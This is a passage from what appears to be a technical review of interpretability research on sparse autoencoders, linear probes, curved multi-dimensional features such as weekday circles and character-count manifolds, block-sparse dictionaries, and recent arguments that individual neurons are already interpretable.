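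TopK was a partial exception. With 100 concepts, its directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 with the true ones, and FISTA on its dictionary scored about 0.87 on new combinations. But only about half of the latents its own encoder activated were correct, so in this case the encoder was weaker than the dictionary. With 5,000 concepts, TopK was no longer an exception, and about 3% of the latents it activated were correct.

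The encoder may also be partly responsible for the bad dictionaries. An SAE learns its decoder directions using the strengths its encoder computes, so poor strengths lead to poor directions. DL-FISTA learned good directions from the same kind of data by optimising the strengths for each input. With 100 concepts, its correlation rose from about 0.5 to 0.98 as the training set grew from 100 to 1,000 examples, whereas TopK and ReLU SAEs levelled off at 0.35 to 0.45 even with 100,000.

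But DL-FISTA is not a ready replacement for SAEs. At 5,000 concepts its directions were about as wrong as theirs, and at 10,000 its correlation had fallen to about 0.3. The oracle succeeds at these sizes, but it depends on a dictionary that nobody has for a real model.

### Results on Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B

The team's tests on eight text-classification datasets, in which SAE latents never beat raw activations, used two language models. The table gives average test accuracy, in per cent, for classifiers trained on each method's output:

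| Model | DL-FISTA | SAE | Raw activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, layer 4 | 92.38 | 92.21 | 92.21 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | 95.79 | 94.63 | 95.62 |

On Gemma, DL-FISTA beat the TopK SAE on all eight datasets and raw activations on six of them. It beat the SAE by an average of 1.2 percentage points, but it beat raw activations by only 0.2 points on both models, which on Pythia is about as large as the variation between training runs. The Pythia dictionaries were also trained on only 50,000 tokens, whereas SAE developers normally use billions.

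These results show that per-input sparse coding is practical with 16,384 directions and loses less information than this SAE. They cannot show whether the SAE's greater loss comes from its dictionary or its encoder, because DL-FISTA changes both. They also do not test new combinations of concepts, because the team knows of no public natural-text benchmark that withholds such combinations.

### Why linear probes still do well

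Linear probes on real models mostly keep working when the data changes, as in the harmful-intent study, which is evidence against severe limits on linear reading. Such limits also can't explain by themselves why SAE probes perform worse than linear ones, since they apply to both. The difference has to come from something specific to SAEs, such as wrong directions or having to read every concept at once.

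The probes may succeed because few concepts are active at a time. If 10 of a million concepts are active instead of 100, then, ignoring constants, the formula for linear decoders requires about 500 dimensions, well below 4,096. The requirement reaches 4,096 at around 38 active concepts. Nobody knows how many are active in a language model, and an SAE's L0 reflects its training settings rather than the model. Even with 100 active concepts, the earlier calculation suggests that a probe for a single concept would do well on typical inputs.

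The tests may also be too easy. Changing the language or the source of the prompts doesn't necessarily combine the concept with others that interfere with it. Vompa's example is "Christmas in July". "Christmas" and "December" usually occur together, so a model can store them in similar directions, and each helps a linear decoder detect the other. In a text about Christmas in July, the decoder loses that help. The worst case also matters more when someone is looking for it, such as an attacker trying to get past a probe. The harmful-intent test included jailbreaks absent from training, which is some evidence that the tests weren't too easy, but those jailbreaks weren't designed to exploit interference in the probe.

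The third possibility is that models make important concepts easy to read. Each neuron in the next layer applies a linear function before its non-linearity, so training should tend to keep the concepts those neurons use free of interference. Elhage and colleagues' toy networks did something similar, representing the two most important features in perpendicular directions. Garg and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Alain and Bengio, who found that linear classifiers extracted concepts such as cats and dogs increasingly well from deeper layers of vision models. Garg and colleagues also note that a layer applies only as many linear functions as it has neurons, far fewer than the number of features the layer below could hold. Training would then put little pressure on a model to make every feature linearly readable at every layer.

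This third explanation would be a problem for SAEs. People build probes for concepts they already consider important, which are likely to be the ones the model represents with little interference. SAEs are meant to find the other concepts, where interference could be worse. Researchers could test this by training probes for both prominent and obscure concepts on text in which each concept never appears alongside certain others, then measuring how much accuracy drops on text in which they appear together.

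## Features that are not single directions

Some features have no single direction of their own. For example, several language models represent the days of the week as points around a circle, and no single direction in the circle's plane represents "day of the week". An SAE can reconstruct such a feature accurately, but it uses a set of latents that each cover only part of the feature.

### The shape a latent assumes

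A latent's value is never negative, so its contribution to a reconstruction always lies on a ray, a line that starts at zero and runs in one direction. An SAE therefore assumes that each feature is a ray, with the distance from zero as the feature's strength, in addition to assuming that features add together.

A single direction works well for a feature such as Arabic script, which is either absent or present to some degree. It works less well for the day of the week, because Tuesday is not a stronger version of Monday. A model could give each day its own direction, at right angles to the others, but that arrangement would not represent the fact that Sunday comes between Saturday and Monday.

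### Circles for days and months

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, searched for features that need more than one dimension. Any two unrelated features look two-dimensional when plotted together, so the researchers needed a definition that excludes such pairs. They call a multi-dimensional feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits them into two parts, a and b, that meet one of these conditions:

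- The parts are independent, so p(a, b) = p(a)p(b). The latitude and longitude of places might be an example.
- The parts form a mixture. On some inputs b stays at zero while a varies, and these inputs do not overlap with the rest. Dog breeds with one direction each would be an example.

A feature is irreducible if no rotation can make its coordinates independent or keep one coordinate fixed over a sizeable part of the feature. A circle meets this definition. Its coordinates, cos θ and sin θ, are not independent, because when one is 1 the other must be 0. Neither stays fixed over a sizeable part of the circle, because a straight line crosses a circle at no more than two points. Real activations meet these conditions only roughly, so the team scored how closely each candidate met them.

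"Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" searched for multidimensional features by grouping SAE latents with similar decoder directions and reconstructing activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2, three of the 1,000 groups showed the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century, each in order around a circle. These groups ranked 9th, 15th and 28th on the paper's combined score. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months.

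The next step was to test whether models use the circles. Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 questions such as "Two days from Monday is" and 125 of 144 similar questions about months. Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. The researchers then intervened on the token for the day:

1. They fitted a linear map from the activation's five main principal components to the point (cos 2πd/7, sin 2πd/7), where d is the number of the day.
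2. They moved that point to the position of a different day.
3. They set the rest of the activation to its average over all prompts, so that the model could not fall back on another copy of the information.
4. They measured how far the model's preference shifted to the answer for the new day.

In early layers, replacing only the part of the activation in the circle's plane had almost the same effect as replacing the whole activation. Moving the point inside and outside the circle showed that the model's answer depended mainly on the point's angle. At layer 8 of Mistral, the plane found by grouping SAE latents worked nearly as well as the fitted one. It also worked at layer 6, where the map fitted at layer 8 had no effect. The SAE latents therefore captured the circle as a group, although no single latent represented it.

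GPT-2 also represents days of the week and months in circles, but it correctly answered only 8 of 49 arithmetic questions about days and 10 of 144 about months. Finding a circular feature therefore doesn't show that the model uses it for arithmetic. Engels and colleagues found few other interpretable multi-dimensional features, and could not say whether such features are rare or their search missed them.

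### Covering a circle with latents

A small calculation shows why reconstruction scores do not reveal the problem. Suppose that points lie evenly on a circle of radius one, and that an SAE has N latents whose directions are evenly spaced around it. Only one latent may fire on each point. If a point lies at an angle θ from the nearest direction, the best value for that latent is cos θ, which leaves a squared error of sin²θ. The angle varies evenly between −π/N and π/N, so the average error is

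unexplained share = ½ (1 − sin(2π/N) / (2π/N))

| Latents | Angle between neighbours | Unexplained share |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90° | 18% |
| 8 | 45° | 5.0% |
| 16 | 22.5° | 1.3% |
| 32 | 11.25° | 0.3% |

Each doubling of the SAE's width cuts the error to about a quarter, so explained variance is high and keeps rising. But every latent still fires only on its own arc, and nothing in the dictionary indicates that the arcs join up. Researchers call this tiling. At N = 8, a linear map from the activation could predict only 5% of the remaining error, so nearly all of it would count as nonlinear "dark matter".

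If two latents could fire at once, four would be enough to reconstruct every point on the circle exactly, with directions at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°. An L1 penalty can still favour tiling, because the total activation averages 4/π, or about 1.27, for the exact solution and only 0.99 for a tiling with 16 latents. With λ = 0.1, and ignoring shrinkage, the exact solution has a loss of 0.127, while the tiling has a lower loss of 0.112 (0.013 from reconstruction error and 0.099 from the penalty). Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained ReLU SAEs on a circle and found that they tiled it ever more finely, and that dozens of latents could be added before the loss stopped falling.

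### A curve for counting characters

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, found that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the number of characters in the current line with a more complicated shape. The model needs this count to predict line breaks in text with a fixed line width. A linear regression on activations after the first layer predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, which might suggest that it has a single direction.

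Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, and the averages formed a twisting curve. Six dimensions captured 95% of its variance. The curve is a one-dimensional manifold, because one number is enough to locate a point on it. They argue that the bending is a compromise, because a straight line would not separate neighbouring counts well enough and 150 perpendicular directions would take up too much of the activation space.

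The team had trained a crosscoder, which is similar to an SAE but works on several layers at once, with 10 million latents. Ten of these latents covered the curve in overlapping segments. One was active between about 35 and 55 characters, and another between about 45 and 65. Two or three were active at a time, and together the ten reproduced the curve closely, apart from small kinks near each latent's direction.

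The curve also affects what the model does. On one prompt, the researchers replaced the six-dimensional part of the activation with its average for a different count, and the model's line-break prediction changed accordingly. Removing this part substantially worsened the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break.

The model predicts line breaks by comparing the count with the line width, which has its own curve. Some attention heads, the parts of the model that move information between tokens, rotate one curve so that it lines up with the other at a certain offset. Described in latents, this step is a long list of interactions between count latents and width latents. Gurnee and colleagues call this added complexity a "complexity tax", but they also say the latents led them to the curve. Their earlier attempts with probes had failed, partly because they did not yet know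 which quantities to look for.

### Position stored as size

Circles and counting curves each occupy a small subspace. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found a representation whose variables don't occupy separate subspaces. They trained gated recurrent units (GRUs), an older type of network that reads tokens one by one and keeps a single running state, to repeat sequences of up to nine tokens drawn from 30 symbols. The smallest networks represented each symbol with the same direction in every position and encoded the position by changing the vector's magnitude.

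For a simplified version, take two symbols, a and b, with perpendicular directions, and let the scale be 1 for the first position and 0.1 for the second. The four possible sequences are then stored as follows:

| Sequence | Amount of a | Amount of b |
|---|---|---|
| b, b | 0 | 1.1 |
| b, a | 0.1 | 1 |
| a, b | 1 | 0.1 |
| a, a | 1.1 | 0 |

The two amounts always add up to 1.1, so all four points lie on a straight line, in the order of the table. The second symbol alternates between b and a along that line, so no linear probe can identify it. An SAE with one latent per symbol would reconstruct every sequence perfectly, but a researcher who only checked which latents fired could not tell "a, b" from "b, a".

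To read the sequence, the network has to find the largest component, subtract it, and then look at what remains. The researchers compare this to peeling an onion. They tested the idea by editing the stored sequence in three ways and checking whether the network repeated the edited version:

| Size of state | One subspace per position | One subspace per pair of neighbours | Onion edit |
|---|---|---|---|
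| 64 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.87 |
| 128 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.89 |
| 256 | 0.18 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| 1,024 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

Onion edits also work on large networks that have a separate subspace for each position, so a successful edit does not prove that a network uses an onion code. The evidence that the small networks use one is stronger because both linear alternatives fail there. Linear probes and ordinary non-linear probes also failed on these networks, and only decoders that removed each symbol before reading the next succeeded. A separate direction for each of thirty symbols in each of nine positions would require 270 directions, but the networks' state has only 48 or 64 numbers. Csordás and colleagues suspect that large language models face a similar constraint because they have many features to store, but did not test this.

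### Linear in a wider sense

Defenders of the linear representation hypothesis can accept the circles by changing what counts as one feature. Engels and colleagues themselves propose

x = V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + …

where each fᵢ is now a short list of numbers instead of a single strength, and the columns of Vᵢ span that feature's subspace. Activations are still sums, and a researcher can still replace one feature by a linear operation, as the experiments on weekdays did. Onion codes do not fit this picture because different positions share the same subspace. But the evidence for them comes from small recurrent networks on an artificial task, and with 512 or more units the same kind of network learned separate subspaces.

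This is a good defence of the hypothesis, but it helps SAEs less because a latent is still a ray, however broadly we define a feature. The circles and curves also come from large language models, so they are not a quirk of toy networks.

### Whether curved features use up the dictionary

If extra latents can always tile a common curve more finely, a wider SAE might spend its capacity on this instead of learning rare features. Michaud and colleagues model the choice as a budget. Feature i is active with frequency pᵢ and receives nᵢ latents, so the total loss is

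p₁L₁(n₁) + p₂L₂(n₂) + …

where Lᵢ(nᵢ) is the loss on feature i when it has nᵢ latents. For an ordinary feature, the first latent lowers the loss and further ones achieve nothing. For a curved feature, the loss may keep falling in proportion to n^−β. If the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), and every feature is curved, two outcomes are possible:

- If α is smaller than β, the number of features found grows in proportion to the number of latents.
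- If β is smaller than α, it grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)), where N is now the total number of latents.

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, for example, ten times as many latents would find only about five times as many features. Even one curved feature can greatly reduce the number of features an SAE finds. In one simulation, where the most common feature was curved and all others were ordinary, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

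The circle above is harmless by this standard because its reconstruction error falls as 1/N², so β = 2. Higher-dimensional surfaces are worse. On hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions, the researchers measured a β of about 0.05, and an SAE could use at least 10,000 latents on the higher-dimensional spheres.

But real features also vary in strength, which fills the space between the surface and the origin. When the researchers let the distance from the origin vary between 0.5 and 2, the SAEs stopped tiling and used about two latents per dimension. They consider this the strongest argument that manifolds do no harm in practice.

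The encoder probably explains the change. Suppose a latent fires within 22.5° of its direction on a circle of radius 1, so its threshold is cos 22.5° ≈ 0.92. At radius 0.5 it never fires, and at radius 2 it fires up to about 62° away, so the tiles overlap. This argument does not apply to a TopK SAE without encoder biases, because rescaling the activation does not change which latents have the largest values. The experiments covered only ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, so TopK SAEs might still tile.

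Evidence from real models is limited. Michaud and colleagues estimate α at roughly 0.5 to 0.7 from how quickly firing frequencies fall across Gemma Scope latents. They appear to have read the measured exponents, −0.57 and −0.74, as −α, but their own formula makes them −(1 + α). That would make α negative, which is in the range where tiling should not be a problem. Latent frequencies are also an unreliable basis for estimating α, since tiling would itself change them.

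An SAE that tiles a curved feature finely should also have many nearly parallel decoder directions. The Gemma Scope SAEs had few, and in the one SAE inspected closely, they involved latents that never fired. An SAE for InceptionV1, an image model, had more, but some may be duplicates. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, dictionaries of different sizes divided the counting curve into very similar ranges, although some latents split further by line width. So there is no clear sign yet that curved features are using up the dictionary in language models.

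### Each design assumes a geometry

Hindupur and colleagues argue that the problem goes beyond curves, because any encoder can isolate a concept only if its latents can fire on a region of that concept's shape. They tested ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK SAEs on artificial clusters of points, each representing a concept.

In two dimensions, a straight line could easily separate the clusters far from the origin but not those closer in. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents reached an F1 of 1 on a distant cluster but never exceeded 0.5 on a closer one. TopK latents did moderately badly on both.

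A second test used clusters that spanned between 6 and 126 dimensions. The TopK SAE explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k exceeded the cluster's number of dimensions. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs instead used more latents on clusters with more dimensions. The two families therefore fail in different cases, and changing the design can reveal some concepts while hiding others.

The team's own design, SpaDE, replaces the encoder's dot products with distances. Each latent has a prototype, which is a point in activation space, and the latents whose prototypes lie closest to the activation take values that sum to 1. SpaDE reached an F1 score of 1 on both kinds of cluster in the first test. But it assumes that distance separates concepts, and its latents can become too specialised. It also tiles, since each latent covers the neighbourhood of one point. All these tests used mutually exclusive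 concepts, whereas SAEs became popular for separating features that occur together. The experiments show that the choice of encoder matters, but they don't measure how much it matters for a language model.

*Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager et al., 2025) makes a similar argument about sequences. The SAE loss is a sum over tokens, with no term that connects one token to the next. In Bayesian terms, this amounts to assuming that the latents on each token are independent of those on earlier tokens, and that the number of active latents follows the same distribution at every position. In the two language models studied, however, the number of dimensions needed to describe the activations rose steadily through a text, and the preceding 500 tokens could account for up to 80% of an activation's variance.

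They also prove that if the number of active latents does not exceed the local dimension of the data, an accurate SAE must switch to different latents between some neighbouring points. This can split a smooth path through a story or conversation into unrelated codes. Their alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, uses attention over earlier tokens to predict part of the activation and applies a sparse code only to the rest. They report that the predictable part follows events in stories and reflects the correct parse of sentences that mislead readers at first, while standard SAEs do poorly on both.

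This criticism applies more to some designs than to others. The same latent can still fire on many consecutive tokens despite an assumption in the loss. Unlike TopK SAEs, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs can also use more latents late in a text.

### Grouping latents after training

If several latents each cover part of one feature, researchers may be able to recombine them. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied how far apart such latents are in Llama-3.1-8B. They trained SAEs of five designs, including Matryoshka, and kept those that explained more than 85% of the variance. They then counted how many latents they needed to reconstruct curves for concepts such as temperature, colour and age.

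Ideally, an SAE would represent a curve in a three-dimensional subspace with about three latents that always work together. The SAEs needed many more, with overlapping ranges and partly redundant roles, which the team calls dilution. To represent calendar years, most SAEs learned some latents that fired on years with the same final digit and others that tracked the decade.

Decoder directions are a poor guide to which latents belong together. Latents on opposite sides of a circle point in opposite directions, yet they represent the same feature. Bhalla and colleagues looked at firing patterns instead. They recorded each latent as sᵢ = 1 when active and −1 when silent, then fitted an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets:

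p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

The first sum runs over pairs of latents and the second over single latents. The terms hᵢ account for how often each latent fires. A positive Jᵢⱼ means two latents tend to fire together more often than their frequencies and the other latents explain, and a negative one means they tend to do so less often. Either sign can suggest that two latents belong to the same curved feature, because latents that tile a curve often replace one another as the input moves along it.

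In a very small test, with three known features and three latents for each, Ising couplings separated the latents cleanly by feature, but cosine similarity between decoder directions did not. Grouping by cosine similarity did find the weekday circle in GPT-2, and it can work when latents that cover adjacent parts of a feature have similar decoder directions. The Ising method also found an unexpected curve for the degree of measurement uncertainty in scientific text. But Bhalla and colleagues describe grouping as a workaround, because latents with mixed roles make the groups unreliable.

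They also suggest that curved features explain several earlier negative results. This is plausible for steering. Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle and we add Thursday's direction to a Monday activation, both with length one. The sum points exactly halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday and has length only 0.45. Adding a much larger multiple of Thursday's direction would bring the angle closer to Thursday but move the activation far off the circle.

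The explanation works less well for differences between training runs. If two SAEs each place eight latents evenly around a circle, the two sets can be offset by at most 22.5°. Matching latents would have a cosine similarity of at least 0.92, above the threshold of 0.7 that Paulo and Belrose used. A circle would look unstable in their test only if very few latents covered it, although surfaces with more dimensions leave more room for disagreement.

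### Blocks in place of directions

The alternative is to build multi-dimensional features into the dictionary. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, from a team that overlaps with Bhalla's, replace single latents with blocks of latents that switch on and off together. Each block g has a small set of directions D_g and a list of values z_g, and the reconstruction is

x̂ = D₁z₁ + D₂z₂ + …

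One version keeps the k blocks with the largest lengths ‖z_g‖ and sets the rest to zero. Entries in an active block can take any value, positive or negative, so a block with two perpendicular directions can represent a whole circle exactly. The length of z_g gives the strength of the feature, and its angle gives the position on the circle.

On artificial mixtures of lines, circles, spheres and other shapes, the best block for a feature reconstructed 93–97% of its variance on average, while the best latent of a TopK SAE managed about 53%. Part of this gap is built into the comparison, since a single ray could never reproduce a sphere. Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, ran a fairer test by also grouping the SAE's latents after training. They used 128 features, half of them curved, and scored the average share of each feature's variance that a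 method recovered:

| Method | Features occur independently | Features occur together |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, single latents | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| SAE, first grouping method | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| SAE, second grouping method | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Blocks | 0.77 | 0.77 |

Grouping closes more than half of the gap when features are independent. It does less well when they tend to occur together, because it relies on firing patterns and can merge separate features that often fire at once. Features in real text are presumably correlated, so the second column is probably more relevant.

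Splitting also occurs with blocks. Even with ideal settings, some curved features ended up in two blocks, and the affected features varied between training runs. Jerpelea and Ananthram reduced this by making overlapping blocks compete, which raised the share of well-recovered features from 0.77 to 0.90. They also saw the opposite error, in which up to three unrelated one-dimensional features shared a block. A mixture of block sizes should have fixed this, but all four of their attempts to train one failed.

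Most results on real models so far come from vision. In DINOv3, an image model, Fel and colleagues found that blocks described activations more compactly than single directions, and that the typical feature had two to four dimensions. They found features for lighting and shadows, and showed that InceptionV1's curve-detecting neurons, each tuned to a different orientation, all read from one continuous curve. Jerpelea and Ananthram also trained blocks on DINOv3 and another image model, but they found that most features were spread over several blocks, and they had to remove quite a few blocks at once to see an effect.

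Later work has extended the method. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) applies blocks to models that control robots, where variables such as gripper position are multi-dimensional. *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026) uses information about objects in images to guide what each block learns, and reports more coherent blocks than those from three comparable methods.

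*From Directions to Regions* (2026) divides a language model's activation space into regions and describes how activations vary within each one, using a statistical model, the mixture of factor analysers. This suits activations that cluster locally, but the method does not start by treating each activation as a sum of many features. When Fel and colleagues applied the published version to their artificial mixtures, it broke up or collapsed the shapes, as the SAE had.

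## Individual neurons as an alternative to learned features

Researchers still have to train a dictionary when they arrange its latents in blocks or groups. In late 2026, several teams argued that training one is often unnecessary, because a language model's own neurons are far easier to understand than the field had assumed. If they are right, researchers partly misdiagnosed the problem they built SAEs to solve.

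### From unreadable neurons to learned dictionaries

The original argument has three steps:

1. Single neurons respond to unrelated inputs, so reading them one at a time doesn't work.
2. The cause is superposition, which spreads each feature over many neurons.
3. Researchers therefore need a learned dictionary to separate the features again.

The early evidence for step 1 looked very strong. Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the median neuron in the one-layer model studied by Bricken and colleagues scored 0 out of 14 on their interpretability rubric, and that an OpenAI project he started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* compared 100 random SAE latents with 100 random MLP neurons in Claude 3 Sonnet and found the latents significantly more interpretable on average.

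Step 2 does not follow from step 1, as Bricken and colleagues' example of a single on-off neuron showed. The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes another case, where a model's features are perpendicular but don't line up with its neurons. Suppose two neurons store two features along (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Each neuron responds to both features, yet there are no more features than neurons, and a rotation separates them. Step 3 also requires SAE training to find the right directions, and on synthetic data it often failed to.

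### Which numbers count as neurons

In most current language models, neuron i of an MLP computes

aᵢ = SiLU(gᵢ · x) × (uᵢ · x)

and adds aᵢwᵢ to the residual stream. The vectors gᵢ, uᵢ and wᵢ are fixed after training, and SiLU is a smooth relative of the ReLU. The activation aᵢ can have either sign. When gᵢ · x is large and positive, SiLU barely changes it, so

aᵢ ≈ (gᵢ · x)(uᵢ · x) = ¼[((uᵢ + gᵢ) · x)² − ((uᵢ − gᵢ) · x)²]

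Strong positive activations therefore come from inputs along uᵢ + gᵢ, and strong negative ones from inputs along gᵢ − uᵢ. Because these directions differ, recent studies treat a neuron's two signs, or poles, as separate units.

Other studies use "neuron" for a coordinate of the residual stream or of the MLP's output. No nonlinearity acts on those coordinates one at a time, so there is little reason to expect a feature to line up with any of them. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters in Llama 3.1 8B by looking for the smallest set of units, or circuit, that makes the model choose "are" after "The parents" and "is" after "The parent". Circuits made of MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of MLP output coordinates.

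With a better method for ranking units, about 200 neurons were enough to preserve nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb when each of the remaining neurons was fixed at its average. The same result took about as many SAE latents. Part of the apparent advantage of SAEs in earlier circuit studies therefore came from comparing them with the wrong coordinates.

Arora and colleagues also traced how the model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. From the 257 neurons the method returned, they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the Texas group made the model name capitals of other states. For most of 50 such questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state. Choosing 23 neurons by hand biases the account toward a simple explanation.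 The researchers also acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to read easily.

### Cammarata's rereading of the evidence

Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, published his essay in October 2026. It is an unusual challenge to superposition because he helped find the circuit that first illustrated the idea. In 2019, he and Chris Olah, another interpretability researcher, found a car detector in the image model InceptionV1 that appeared to spread into several dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to read. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination, and he knows of no other published example of such a circuit.

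He also retrained InceptionV1 with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the original's last-layer neurons were interpretable, but he judges 99–100% of the new version's easily interpretable. He then varied the network's size by a factor of 300. Neurons in smaller networks covered broader categories, such as many kinds of car, rather than combining more unrelated things, as superposition predicts.

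His preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B suggest that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He explains most of the remaining mixtures as "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts responding to new patterns during training that build on the ones it already detects. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself". Because "do it yourself" doesn't contain "iy", the combination might look arbitrary to someone who saw only the finished neuron.

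Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says that the percentages depend on how many weak activations one counts and on what counts as one thing. This seriously weakens the 90% figure, since a patient reader can find some link between most pairs of topics. The InceptionV1 result also comes from a new architecture, so it doesn't prove that the old one had no superposition. But evidence of messy neurons in old networks need not support superposition either. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that principal components describe AlexNet, another early image model, better than its neurons do. Since there can't be more principal components than neurons, this advantage could come from features that don't line up with the neurons, as in the rotation example, without any superposition.

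The essay has some theoretical support. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues, 2026) shows that MLPs trained on clustered data develop specialised neurons, a substantial fraction of which fire mainly on inputs from one cluster. The setting is regression, which is much simpler than language modelling.

Goodfire develops and sells interpretability tools. McGrath's *Our Approach to Safety at Goodfire* presents these tools as central to the company's mission, so Goodfire benefits if customers believe that models can be interpreted. This conflict of interest doesn't clearly favour neurons over SAEs, though, because the filter Goodfire built for Rakuten used SAE latents.

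### Tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B

The essay's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), has firmer measurements. It tests whether the neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B are sparse, easy to describe and predictable. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of many small MLPs called experts.

In a test of sparsity, zeroing the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations on every forward pass raised the language-modelling loss by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd.

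To see whether neurons can be described concisely, the team traced which earlier neurons drive each one and which later neurons use its output, then grouped these patterns into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one that was causally dominant. A neuron for Colorado, for instance, also had a rare mode for tornadoes. The analysis includes random directions as a baseline, which is necessary because Heap and colleagues found easily described latents even in transformers with random weights.

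To test predictability, AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote descriptions of them. A judge model given only a description could distinguish text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The test is fairly easy because a description that is much too broad can pass it. For a neuron that activates on mentions of Colorado, "places in the western United States" would do nearly as well as "Colorado", because random text seldom mentions any of those places.

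A harder test replaced a neuron's strong activations with values predicted from its description. This reversed 73% of the restorable damage caused by removing the neuron. The agents also wrote text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens, so the descriptions did more than summarise examples the agents had already seen.

In a reply to the sparsity result, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) noted that Tigges and colleagues had pruned only the experts chosen for each token, keeping 320 of 4,096 neurons, and had not pruned the shared expert that processes every token. With the shared expert included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons, although a better way of ranking neurons reduced the share needed to 12%.

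The reply also measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in loss within the same 2.9%. In Gemma 3, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. That is an average of about 4,600 neurons in each of its 62 layers, whereas SAEs usually have a few dozen to a few hundred active latents. This comparison puts neurons at a disadvantage, because pruning every layer at once is a stricter test than SAE developers usually set. Even so, the neurons are much less sparse than SAE latents, and a person could not inspect that many for every token.

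### What a neuron adds to the output

Researchers traditionally judged neurons by what makes them fire. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic and its Fellows Program, instead examines what neurons contribute. A neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector wᵢ, whatever activated it, so researchers can ask what that vector means.

The main example is neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It fires on two unrelated questions, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, it makes the model more likely to output "John". An automated description based on when the neuron fires did not mention John.

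In about 1% or fewer of sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. Neurons' outputs also kept roughly the same meaning when moved to most other layers. Facts did depend on many neurons, and many usually had to be changed before the model got a fact wrong. But the neurons involved generally represented concepts related to the fact. Superposition within the MLP predicts otherwise, because neurons shared by several features should often add vectors that mix those features.

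The 1% figure depends on the J-lens, the tool that translates vectors into words. The J-lens estimates how a change at one layer affects the model's output, averaged over many positions in text. According to Ayonrinde and Lindsey in the October 2026 *Circuits Updates*, some of those positions contribute very noisy gradients that corrupt the average. Because the J-lens reads out words, it will also tend to miss contributions that no word describes, such as the angle on a circle representing the weekdays. It also counts "John" as one concept only because the password cracker and the Gospel's author share that name.

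### Neurons inside learned dictionaries

If neurons are good units, SAE-like methods should rediscover some of them. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) looks for them in 13 open-source transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict an MLP's output from its input. It counts a latent as a copy of a neuron if its encoder and decoder directions both have a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with those of the neuron. In the late layers of Gemma 3 models, such copies made up 5.9% of the dictionary but 57.9% of all latent activations for the 1B model, and 37.1% of the dictionary but 82.8% of activations for the 27B model.

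The copies also account for much of what stays the same when training starts from another random seed:

| Transcoder width | Latents found with both seeds | Neuron copies among them |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 (78%) |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 12,600 (62%) |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 (48%) |

Slightly more than half of the latents that recur across seeds in Shabalin and Piotrowski's widest transcoder are not neuron copies, although they write that only neuron copies recur. Their results still suggest that stable latents in a transcoder often come from the model's architecture, a possibility not considered in the earlier comparisons of seeds.

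The researchers kept only the strongest neurons and trained a linear map to correct the MLP's output. This kept the model's predictions closer to the original than transcoders did, but reconstructed the MLP's output less accurately. The researchers infer that transcoders use part of their capacity on structure that doesn't affect the model's predictions.

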